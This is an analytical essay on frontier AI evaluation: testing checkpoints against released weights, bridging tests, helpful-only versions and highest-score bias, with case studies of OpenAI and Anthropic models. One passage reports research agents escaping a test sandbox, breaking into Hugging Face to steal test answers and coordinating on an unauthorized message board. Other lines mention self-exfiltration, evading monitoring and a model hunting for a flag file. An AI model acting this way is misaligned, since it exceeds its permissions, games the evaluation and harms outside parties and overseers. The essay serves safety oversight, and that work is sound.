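In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing models only before release copies a method designed for ordinary products. Carmakers crash-test cars before selling them because cars mainly endanger the people who use them, but a powerful AI model can endanger the public before its developer releases it.

METR described three ways a model could cause harm before its release. Somebody could steal the weights, employees could misuse the model, or the model itself could pursue goals its developers never intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. A test just before release does little about any of these if the company has already been using the model for months. Theft is the hardest to undo. A company can shut off public access or stop internal use, but once it has trained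 a model, somebody can steal the weights.

METR recommended that developers forecast a model's capabilities before training it and test for dangerous ones, at a minimum, before widespread internal use. This is stricter than testing a near-final checkpoint a few weeks before launch, because employees may already be using the model by then. METR gave as much weight to security, internal monitoring and openness as to testing.

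At the time, this argument was mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing the cyberattack skills of several of its models. It had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that normally block high-risk activity to measure the most they could do. Agents built on the models escaped the isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they took answers to the test from a production database. OpenAI (2026), which disclosed its role on July 21, concluded that the agents had been pursuing the narrow goal of solving the test.

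METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had received an alert about suspicious agent activity on June 27, but its on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

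*OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, but that an internal research model drove most of it. OpenAI first called this model "pre-release", then explained a week later that it was a research prototype it had never meant to release. A rule requiring tests before release would therefore never have applied to the prototype, whichever checkpoint the rule named.

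The incident closely fits METR's argument, though it doesn't show that earlier capability testing would have prevented the attack. The attack happened during a capability test, with safeguards deliberately reduced. Early testing is itself hazardous, and more so as models become more capable, so it needs reliable containment and monitoring. After the incident, OpenAI said it would restrict network access during tests, alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, and automatically pause work if nobody resolved them.

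OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with ChatGPT's production scaffolding and system prompt, CyberScoop reported. A test of the release configuration could therefore have greatly understated how likely the models were to attack infrastructure in the setting where they did the damage. OpenAI said it would start running its safety benchmarks on models it doesn't release.

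OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use. OpenAI also encrypted the checkpoints. Anthropic, which had its own incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR now asks developers to share evidence about their internal incidents, arguing that a traditional test before release can't show whether models are learning to evade monitoring.

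### The release date

The reasons so far support testing early checkpoints in addition to the released model, not instead of it. The main reason to test an earlier checkpoint instead is commercial. The company has set a launch date, and the slow tests have to finish before it. Developers keep improving the model until shortly before the launch, so only an earlier checkpoint is available for long enough to complete those tests.

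Developers rarely say how they choose a launch date, so outsiders have to infer how much the schedule affects testing. The length of the testing window is some evidence. A company that gave outsiders an unfinished model purely for safety would probably do so months ahead, early enough for the findings to change the training. A seven-day window looks more like whatever time was left before launch. miclchen quotes Anthropic as saying that the outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came at "fairly short notice".

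Tests done under commercial pressure can still be useful. In one week with a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, SecureBio found that the model outscored all of the group's human experts on tests of biological knowledge. But when a developer says it used an old checkpoint because expert studies take a long time, that is only part of the reason, since the company also decided not to wait.

### Why not test again at the end?

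Critics can accept the arguments above and still ask for a test of the final weights, as METR does. In the same essay that called for earlier testing, it described testing before deployment as "likely a necessary measure", though insufficient by itself, and added that developers should not stop doing it.

Developers object that testing the released model adds cost and delay, as the OpenAI employee did in the dispute over o1. A better argument is that repeating the tests after every change would delay safety fixes. Suppose that the slowest study takes eight weeks and that any change to the weights means starting it again. If a red teamer finds a jailbreak in week seven, the developer has to either leave it unfixed or delay the release by another eight weeks. During that delay, users stay on the previous model, which may be easier to misuse. OpenAI says that Astra withstands jailbreaks significantly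 better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so delaying Astra would have left users with weaker safeguards, though also with a less capable model.

This is a serious argument against repeating every study, but it doesn't apply to tests that software can run and score. OpenAI ran a final round of automated tests on the launched GPT-4.5. METR produced its preliminary report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max two days after learning that it should rerun its tests. These repeats take little compute compared with the 700,000 GPU hours OpenAI spent looking for jailbreaks, and they cover hacking and autonomous work, where the late training of o1 was most likely to have changed the results.

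Studies with people are harder to fit in, but a staged release could make room for them. The developer would freeze the model, give it to a limited group, and finish the slow tests on the same weights before opening access to everyone. OpenAI did something like this when it continued testing GPT-5.6's safeguards during the preview. It also released Astra first to a limited set of organizations, but it planned to reach paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", which left too little time for an eight-week study.

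## The case for testing the released weights

A developer that finishes its slow tests during a limited release gives some customers a model it hasn't fully tested. Critics of checkpoint testing want the developer to finalize the weights, have them tested, and only then give customers access.

1. A decision to release a model rests on a claim about that model, namely that it isn't too dangerous to release.
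2. Training that follows a test can add dangerous capability.
3. A developer under pressure to launch should not be the only judge of whether the late training did so.
4. Therefore, somebody must test the released weights before release.

Companies rarely deny the first premise, but they can obscure it. OpenAI's o1 card presented its results as covering the whole o1 family, which holds for the released model only if the versions are alike in the respects tested. The second premise is only that late training can add capability. Olmo 3's 20-point gain in following precise instructions shows this for an ordinary ability, and nothing suggests that dangerous abilities are an exception. How useful a retest is depends on how often late training adds capability and how much it adds.

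The conclusion doesn't quite follow, though. If the developer shouldn't be the only judge, a second judge could read the developer's training records instead of testing the model. The developer could also make its safety buffer wide enough to cover any plausible late gain in capability, which some people who follow company testing closely think would make a test of the final model unnecessary.

So the critics also have to show that testing the released model is more reliable than these alternatives, and in a case like o1 it probably is. A description such as "better instruction following" gives a reviewer little idea of how far hacking scores will rise, while running the hacking tasks again measures the rise directly. A developer also needs to know how much late training usually adds to scores before it can choose a sensible buffer, and it can learn this only by testing both the checkpoint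 and the released version of at least some models.

### The Financial Times report

The criticism reached a wide audience on April 11, 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the new o3 had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

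In the same report, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff said it was "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated", as quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. The newspaper had eight sources for the shorter testing time but only one, unnamed, for the remark about checkpoints. The single source matters little, because OpenAI had already disclosed in its system cards for o1 and o3-mini that it tested checkpoints other than the released model, and the dispute was over whether this did any harm.

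According to The Decoder's paraphrase, OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also said automation had made testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, defended the balance between speed and thoroughness.

"Nearly identical" could mean that the weights differ little, that the scores differ little, or that no risk rating would change. Similar weights don't guarantee similar scores, as Olmo 3's uneven gains from extra reinforcement learning showed. For o1, an OpenAI employee had said publicly that the released model was better than the tested checkpoint. OpenAI could have supported its reply by publishing both versions' scores on the same tests, but the published accounts of the reply contain no such scores.

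A developer that tests the final weights will still underestimate the released model if it doesn't also test versions trained further to imitate a skilled misuser. Refusal training can hide still more of what the model can do. In the newspaper report, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who once led its dangerous capability testing, said that OpenAI had committed to testing such customized versions of its models. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models.

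### Can developers judge their own late changes?

The premise about schedule pressure is the most contentious, since it questions the judgment of the people who know the model best. The most direct testimony comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy. He said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a model that crossed certain thresholds could have forced a costly slowdown. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports the remark, along with Karnofsky's view that Anthropic had not made unreasonable calls. He was talking about thresholds, but a company deciding whether late training mattered faces the same pressure.

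Gallagher also describes a case from Google. On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, asked about new risk evaluations, Google answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

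That suspicion is an inference from the dates. Deep Think also uses more computing power on each answer, so new training may not explain the whole gain, and a puzzle test doesn't measure dangerous capabilities. But Google could have published its additional evaluations, and without them outsiders had to trust its account.

A developer can also misjudge a change. In spring 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, OpenAI later admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Adler says that OpenAI had not tested for this tendency, although Anthropic had published free tests in 2023 (Frazier and Adler, 2025). He ran them himself in about an hour for perhaps 20 cents. The episode concerns propensity, not dangerous capability,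 but it suggests that developers don't always run cheap checks when they exist.

### What the critics ask for

A developer can address the former employee's complaint either by freezing the weights and releasing the version it evaluated or by evaluating the version it is about to release. People who share the complaint disagree about which they want and how much testing is enough.

| Demand | What the developer does | Main cost | What it can miss |
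|---|---|---|---|
| Full repeat | Runs every test again on the released weights | Slow studies with people start over | Whatever weak elicitation missed the first time |
| Partial repeat (a bridging test) | Reruns a selection, usually tests that software can score | Days of work | Gains in areas it doesn't retest |
| Frozen version | Stops changing the weights, then tests for a fixed period | The launch waits, and a fix to the weights may restart the clock | Changes after launch |

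thezvi comes closest to asking for a full repeat. He wrote that he assumed the risk ratings in the o1 card rested on another round of preparedness tests on the final o1 and o1 pro, and that he wouldn't know until OpenAI said so explicitly. OpenAI's practice with GPT-4.5 was nearer to a partial repeat.

Adler argued for a "minimum testing period" in a post five days after the Financial Times report. In the podcast, he suggests a norm of waiting at least a few weeks between having a system ready and launching it, and says the current interval is a few days. If the company doesn't change the weights during that wait, the version is effectively frozen. On how long the freeze should last, miclchen quotes AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, which says that assessing a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days. The European code of practice gives the same figure.

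Some calls for testing don't specify which version of a model developers should test. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants developers to test a model before it reaches the public, keep evaluating it afterwards, and publish the results. Read strictly, that means testing the model the public gets, but a developer could claim to comply by testing a near-final checkpoint, so a rule meant to cover the released weights has to name them.

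In June 2026, OpenAI proposed strengthening the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the US government's leading body for evaluating frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). Any rule that gives outside testers a minimum testing period must also specify when that period starts. If it could start when the tester receives an early checkpoint, a developer could hand over the final weights near the end of the period and still launch on time. Starting the period when the tester receives the final weights would prevent this.

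### Would a waiting period backfire?

Adler argues that all AI companies should accept the delay that testing causes. In the podcast, he says that no AI company would choose its present safety practices if it had no competitors close behind, and that a company that slows down alone can't count on the others to do the same. A minimum testing period would leave the companies' order unchanged if it applied to all of them, but would put a company behind if it applied only to that one. If capability doubles every four months, as time horizons do in METR's faster trend, a rival that doesn't wait would gain about 17% on a company that waits four weeks.

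That delay doesn't build up from one release to the next, because the developer can train the next model while testers examine the frozen one. A standing rule therefore delays every release by four weeks but doesn't have to reduce the number of releases.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that a mandatory wait would do harm even if every company had to observe it. Qi's paper, which has not gone through peer review, models two firms racing to release. A model gets better with development time, and the firm that releases first takes most of the market. A firm that releases at time t earns

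e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s,

where r is the rate at which it discounts later profits, v(q(t)) is the value of a model of quality q, and s is the firm's market share. In the paper's worked example, competition pushes both firms to release at t = 0.38, though society would do best if they waited until 2.64.

Qi then adds a rule that a firm must announce its model, freeze it, and wait for a period Δ before release. According to the paper, both firms respond by announcing exactly Δ earlier, so the release date stays the same and the public gets a less developed model. In the example, a wait of half the original development time lowers quality from 0.32 to 0.17 on a scale that ends at 1.

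But the paper's own profit formula doesn't support this. A firm that freezes its model at time a and releases it at a + Δ earns

e^(−r(a+Δ)) × v(q(a)) × s = e^(−rΔ) × [e^(−ra) × v(q(a)) × s].

The expression in brackets is the payoff without the rule, with a in place of t. The factor in front doesn't depend on the date a firm picks, so it doesn't change which date is best. Both firms should freeze their models at 0.38, as before, and release them Δ later at the same quality. The rule could still backfire if it applied to only one firm, because that firm would have to freeze earlier to match a rival that didn't have to wait.

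Qi's model also assumes that harm falls as development continues. That is reasonable for harms reduced by better refusals and reliability, but an AI model's ability to help with a cyberattack tends to rise with training. A firm that froze its AI model early would release one that was easier to misuse but less able to help an attacker. Qi acknowledges that a wait would improve quality if firms could keep developing during it, but then the reviewer would again be testing a different model from the one released.

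### Models that change within weeks

OpenAI replaced the first version of o1 after 12 days. A freeze of 20 business days to test that version would have lasted more than twice as long as it was in use. Requiring a freeze for every update would delay small improvements and safety fixes, but if the rule covered only the first release, it could stop applying to the model in use within two weeks.

A sensible rule would match the amount of testing to the size of the change. Once a developer has fully tested one released version, it can run the automated tests on each update and repeat the slow studies only when the automated scores change. This takes less work than testing a new model. The GPT-4o update shows why developers should check even when they expect a subtle change.

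The objection also depends on the old version disappearing when a newer one comes out. Companies can withdraw a model that runs on their own servers, but they can't recall weights they have published. The first public version stays available for as long as anyone keeps a copy, so the case for testing those exact weights is strongest for open models.

Models that learn continuously would pose a harder problem. Current evaluations assume that training ends before release, as the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* points out, and a system that keeps adapting to its users could drift until the original results no longer apply. With no final weights to test, evaluators would have to rely mostly on regular testing after release.

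### Tests crowded into the last days

Requiring tests only of the final weights could also make testing worse, because a company under pressure would have a reason to put off earlier tests. In the podcast, Adler similarly warns that requirements applying only at release could lead companies to postpone both testing and release while they use the model internally, where he thinks the risk may be highest.

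Outside testers would struggle with last-minute testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that the pace of development and soaring computing costs are already straining them. Some observers would rather give testers a nearly finished model and enough time than the final model in a hurry. They are probably right when little post-training remains, because a rushed test can miss more capabilities than a few days of training would add.

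But a developer doesn't have to choose between them. Company safety policies typically call for evaluations during training, before release and after it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and a final test can build on the earlier ones. Suppose that a developer has given checkpoint K both a long study and a short automated test, and has time to give the released model R only the short one. It can estimate the missing result:

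s(R, long) ≈ s(K, long) + [s(R, short) − s(K, short)].

In a hypothetical case, the checkpoint scored 30% on the long study and 40% on the short test, and the released model scores 50% on the short test. The estimate for the released model on the long study is then 40%. This estimate relies on late training raising both scores by the same amount. That is plausible when both tests involve hacking with software tools, but not when the short test involves hacking and the long study measures how well the model advises biologists.

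The short test also needs enough tasks. With 40 tasks and a 45% success rate, as in the American institute's test of o1, two separate runs must differ by about 22 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 400 tasks, about 7 points are enough. A bridging test on a few dozen tasks can therefore detect a large jump but can't confirm that two versions are nearly identical.

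## The case for testing several versions and reporting the highest score

A bridging test on the released model can mislead even if it has many tasks, because the model may refuse the dangerous ones, and the score then partly measures refusal. Supporters of a third position argue that no single version can show both what a model can do and how the product behaves. They want developers to test the released model, earlier snapshots and a helpful-only version, and to judge the release by the highest score among them.

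### What refusals do to a score

Suppose a model attempts a share a of the tasks in a test and solves a share c of those it attempts. Its score is

s = a × c.

In a hypothetical example, an older model attempts 50% of the tasks and solves half of those, for a score of 25%. Its successor attempts only 30% but solves 70% of those, for a score of 21%. A test of the released weights would show a slight decline. Helpful-only versions that attempted every task would score 50% and 70%, assuming the refused tasks are no harder than the rest.

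Testers can try to jailbreak the released model, but the result depends on how good their jailbreaks are, and an attacker with more time may find better ones. A low score from a helpful-only version is more reassuring because it still holds if the refusals fail, provided that version is as able as the released one. A high score means that a safe release depends on the safeguards, which the developer has to test on the version and settings that users get. Testing the final weights is therefore necessary, but it measures ability only on tasks the model doesn't refuse.

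When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, released on September 1, 2026, refusals tended to lower the results of expert red teaming, trials with human participants and automated tests on known biological weapons. Anthropic therefore took several of the published scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. In a test of covert influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people as targets, but a version that refused the tasks, as the fully trained Claude Opus 5 did, would not have scored in that range.

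Refusals aren't a problem in every test. Anthropic used the final version of Mythos 5.1 for its two tests relevant to novel biological weapons. In one, the model designs RNA sequences, and in the other it predicts which modified virus shells will assemble correctly. Those viruses don't cause disease, and gene therapists use them to deliver DNA, so the tasks give a model little reason to refuse.

Testing a helpful-only version can also understate a model's ability. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Red teamers using it noted overoptimistic plans, scaling errors and doses that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic saw some of these faults in other versions too, but thought they might be more pronounced in the helpful-only one. If so, some of the weaknesses the red teamers found come from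 the test version rather than the released model.

### The six snapshots of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from February 2025, gives an unusually clear account of testing six snapshots for dangerous capabilities.

| Snapshots | Description |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Early | An early snapshot with minimal fine-tuning |
| H-only V1 and V2 | Two helpful-only preview models |
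| Preview V3.1 and V3.3 | Two release candidates |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | The released model |

Where possible, Anthropic tested each snapshot with and without extended thinking, the model's new reasoning mode. It generally repeated every evaluation on every snapshot, giving priority to later ones because they were more likely to resemble the released model. Testing early also let staff adapt the evaluations to the new mode before they needed final results.

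Some snapshots did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, while others did better on cybersecurity or autonomous work. Any single version, including the released one, would therefore have scored below another in at least one area. Anthropic did not say with this finding which snapshots led in each area or by how much.

Anthropic responded by using the highest score that any version achieved. Those scores went into an internal report for the chief executive, the executive in charge of the safety policy, the board, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company. The public card gives the released model's results unless it states otherwise, so readers can't see how far the highest scores exceeded those in the card.

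Anthropic didn't repeat its slowest study on the released model. Participants had 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, with or without help from a version of the model whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. Outside participants scored 24% on average without the model and 50% with it, and Anthropic employees scored 27% and 57%. In both groups, the average score was about 2.1 times as high with the model. Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk.

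To connect these trials to the release, Anthropic ran a bridging test, which OpenAI did not report for o1. Anthropic checked that the final model's scores on all automated evaluations fell within the distribution of scores from the snapshot used in the trials. This was reasonable evidence against a large change. To reach a ratio of 2.8, the outside participants would have had to average 67% instead of 50%, and a gain that big would probably have shown up in the automated biology tests. A smaller gain might not have, since scores among the participants using the model varied by around 20 points.

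Anthropic concluded that the model was far enough below the next threshold to release with its existing safeguards, called ASL-2. It also said there was a substantial probability that its next model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

### Which versions developers test now

Anthropic still tests several snapshots, but it doesn't combine their scores in the same way every time.

| Model | Versions tested | Published scores |
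|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Six snapshots, two of them helpful-only | Final model by default; the highest scores went into an internal report |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Several snapshots and a helpful-only version | Highest score on each chemical and biological test; elsewhere the final model by default |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) | Several snapshots, including an earlier helpful-only one | Several known-weapons scores from the helpful-only snapshot; novel-weapons scores from the final model |

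For Opus 5, Anthropic published the highest scores to estimate the model's capability ceiling, but it also relied on the poor performance of an early snapshot. It had Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 each plan a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaign meant to produce 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. The early Opus 5 snapshot delivered 17 unranked designs in one run, and in another it delivered none and did nothing for the last eight hours. Anthropic cited these runs as part of its case that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5 and did not cross the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons.

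That is the opposite of the highest-score rule. An early snapshot's success suggests that the released model may be able to do the same, but its failure is much weaker evidence that the released model would fail, because later training might have fixed the habit that caused it. Here the model got stuck checking its own work, a kind of fault that post-training can reduce. Anthropic also described the same habit more generally in Opus 5, so the early snapshot was not its only evidence, but it acknowledged that it had not run these experiments at scale.

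The Mythos 5.1 card contains conflicting statements about which versions Anthropic tested. In its summary of findings, Anthropic wrote that it had run all the evaluations "in this section" on the final snapshot, but two pages later it wrote that several scores came from the earlier helpful-only snapshot. It also called the earlier snapshot "representative" in its description of the experts' work, without giving a comparison there.

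In 2026, OpenAI gave outside testers more than one version of at least two models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In April 2025, it had given outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini as well as the final launch candidates. METR's results came from the early checkpoints.

In one test of o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI had red teamers compare answers to prompts with images, gave them several checkpoints of each model over the testing period, and grouped the results together. This can hide a dangerous version. If one checkpoint gives unsafe answers 10% of the time and another 30%, an equal mix gives 20%, well below the rate of the worse checkpoint.

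Google DeepMind has described testing with a single checkpoint. Outside groups had access to a February 2024 checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", according to its technical report, as quoted by miclchen. In its first answer about the updated Deep Think mode, Google assumed that earlier results carried over, whereas Anthropic's rule is to look for the version that does best.

### Why the highest score is biased upward

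Every test result depends partly on luck, and the version with the highest score probably had good luck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results on a task designed by METR provide realistic numbers. The model had to remove near-duplicate entries from a file, and Anthropic set its threshold for concern at success in 20% of trials. The released model succeeded in 4 of 30, or 13.3%, which Anthropic described as below the threshold but close to it.

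Suppose that 13.3% is the model's true success rate and that a developer tests several equally able snapshots, with 30 independent trials each. A snapshot sets off the alarm if it succeeds at least six times, which happens by luck about 20% of the time. With k snapshots, the chance that at least one sets off the alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.20)^k.

| Snapshots tested | Average highest score | Chance that at least one reaches 20% |
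|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 20% |
| 3 | 18.6% | 49% |
| 6 | 21.5% | 74% |

With six snapshots, the highest score is above the threshold on average, although no snapshot's true ability is. The effect is smaller when each test has more trials. It is also smaller when the snapshots differ in ability, because the highest score then depends more on ability and less on luck.

The released Opus 5 scores may include some of this bias. On one test of planning how to obtain a dangerous virus, its highest score across snapshots was 0.802, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. Luck could easily explain a margin of 0.002. The result made little practical difference because Anthropic was already treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities.

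Changes to the test itself can matter as much. On a virology test, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, the order reversed, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful for CB-1.

In a safety test, overestimating a model's abilities is usually better than underestimating them, since it leads to unnecessary safeguards instead of missing ones. But unnecessary safeguards block legitimate work in biology and security. Reporting the highest score also distorts trends. If a developer tested one snapshot of its last model and six of the next, the reported score could rise from 13.3% to 21.5% with no change in ability.

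A developer can reduce the bias by running the highest-scoring snapshot again with new trials. In the example, a second run would cut the chance of a false alarm from 74% to about 15%, but it could also lead the developer to dismiss a real danger. A snapshot with a true success rate of 25% would get fewer than six successes in about a fifth of its second runs, so a developer shouldn't clear a model on the second run alone.

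The bias matters less when a test measures whether a model can do something at all. Models rarely find a hidden flag by luck, so one success among many attempts is good evidence of ability. Anthropic did notice, though, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved one hacking challenge by searching the file system for the flag instead of exploiting the intended flaw. On such tests, the highest score can even be too low. If one snapshot solves four tasks out of ten and another solves a different four, the highest score is 40%, but together they solved 80%. The released model might be able to solve all eight with better elicitation.

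### The extra work

Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet 20 times on a set of 42 hard software problems, or 840 attempts for one version. Repeating that for six snapshots in two modes would take 10,080 attempts for a single evaluation. The actual number was probably lower, because Anthropic prioritized later snapshots and didn't always test both modes.

Software can test every snapshot, but people can't repeat a two-day planning exercise for each one. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 5 using only automated chemical and biological tests. It skipped expert red teaming and trials with participants because it judged that the model did not advance capabilities beyond Mythos 5.

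Outside testers have even less time for extra versions. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, according to miclchen. A tester that splits a week between two versions has half the time for each, unless it can reuse its setup. It may then miss more ability through weaker elicitation than it would find by testing the second version. An outside tester with so little time probably learns more from one well-chosen version, while the developer runs the less resource-intensive tests on every version.

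### Abilities that appear in the last step

Testing many versions doesn't guarantee that any of them shows what the released model can do. A helpful-only version branches off from the main training run, so it doesn't get any training the developer adds to the main run later.

Suppose that the helpful-only version attempts every task and solves 40%. Late training then raises the main model's ability to 55%, but the released model refuses 60% of the tasks, so it scores only 22%. A developer that tested both versions would report the higher score, 40%, and wrongly conclude that the model was below a 50% threshold.

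The most direct remedy is to make a new helpful-only version from the final weights, but that takes time, and removing refusals may change the model's abilities. A quicker check is to give the old helpful-only version and the released model related tasks that neither refuses, such as the RNA design test. If the released model does much better on those, the helpful-only scores on dangerous tasks are probably out of date, and the developer has a reason to build the new version before release.

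## Released models that scored higher than the version tested

The late gain in that example is hypothetical. Showing a real one requires scores on the same dangerous capability test for both the version testers had and the version users got. Developers seldom publish both. In most known cases, there is a score for the earlier version but only someone's statement that the later one was better.

### GPT-4 and the missing retest

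Before GPT-4 came out in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions of it to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR. The center tested whether the model could, on its own in the outside world, acquire money and computing power, copy itself to new machines and avoid shutdown. In preliminary experiments, the early versions were ineffective at these tasks.

OpenAI published that finding in the GPT-4 system card, along with a reason to discount it. The center had not tested the deployed version, which OpenAI said had improvements relevant to the early versions' weaknesses, including a longer context length (the amount of text a model can work with at once) and, in some cases, better problem solving. OpenAI added that a reliable judgment of the launched model would require the center to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning.

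OpenAI indicated that the released GPT-4 was more capable than the version tested, but the size of the difference is unknown. An OpenAI employee also said the released o1 should outperform the tested checkpoint, but the company published no scores showing by how much.

### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, provides better evidence. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release and offered it only to partner organizations that maintain important software, through Project Glasswing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had a different name when it helped test o1, ran two checkpoints of Mythos Preview on the same simulated attacks.

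AISI calls these simulations cyber ranges. Each is a network with planted weaknesses that the model has to find and link without help. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" imitates an industrial control system. In both, the model starts with access to the network and faces no active defenders. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

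According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the model was the first to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It never finished "Cooling Tower", but AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily reveal a weakness against industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections.

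AISI then received a newer Mythos checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos checkpoint. AISI concluded that estimates of frontier capabilities can change meaningfully between iterations of one model, without a new release.

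#### Which checkpoint did Anthropic release?

AISI did not say whether the checkpoint that finished "Cooling Tower" was the version Anthropic gave to its partners. The clearest account is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It separates an "early" version, taken from an internal checkpoint, from a much stronger "April" version that Anthropic gave to its partners on April 7, and it identifies the April version as the one that finished "Cooling Tower". The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* also says partners received the newer checkpoint, but gives no date.

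Anthropic's system card fits this. Anthropic wrote that its results came from the final snapshot unless it stated otherwise, and then stated otherwise for its outside cybersecurity testers, who had an "early snapshot". It didn't name them. Their results closely match AISI's first round, including a corporate network attack that no model had completed before and a failure on an industrial range. (The card puts the corporate attack at over 10 hours of expert work, where AISI says 20.)

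The released version was therefore very probably the newer one, and it scored higher than the version tested before release. Epoch AI is the only source for the handover date.

AISI's April post presents its results as those of Claude Mythos Preview and does not mention an earlier checkpoint, so readers had little reason to think the partners had something stronger. This affected the public debate, in which some people argued that Anthropic had exaggerated, since GPT-5.5 was about as good on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI thinks the people who compared GPT-5.5 with the early version weren't necessarily wrong, but that the comparison changed once AISI tested the April version.

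The earlier checkpoint's results also led Anthropic to claim wrongly in the system card that the size of the model's improvement was "bounded" by its failure to complete the industrial range within the token limit. A few weeks later, the newer checkpoint completed AISI's industrial range three times. In the same passage, Anthropic had correctly warned that the outside results were a lower bound. The mistake probably made little difference to the release, because Anthropic had already decided to keep the model from the public.

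#### Could the difference be luck?

A rise from 3 to 6 successes is a doubling, but ten attempts is a small number. Fisher's exact test gives the chance of a difference at least this large if the two checkpoints were in fact equally able. There were 9 successes in 20 attempts. If the version made no difference, the chance that exactly 3 of the 9 would fall to the first checkpoint and 6 to the second is

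C(10,3) × C(10,6) / C(20,9) = 25,200 / 167,960 ≈ 15%,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding the more lopsided splits gives 18%, and counting equally lopsided results in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.37. Two equally able models would produce a gap this big more than a third of the time. Taken alone, a 3-in-10 result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and a 6-in-10 result with anything from about 26% to 88%.

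"Cooling Tower" adds some evidence. Epoch AI counts every model other than the April version at 0 of 10 there, and the same test on 0 and 3 successes gives p ≈ 0.21. Across both ranges, the newer checkpoint had 9 of the 12 successes. With each range's total held fixed, one of the two checkpoints would get 9 or more of the 12 by chance about 7% of the time. This assumes that the attempts were independent and that AISI used the same scaffolding both times.

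 Taken together, the two ranges make a real gain more likely than not, though they don't prove one.

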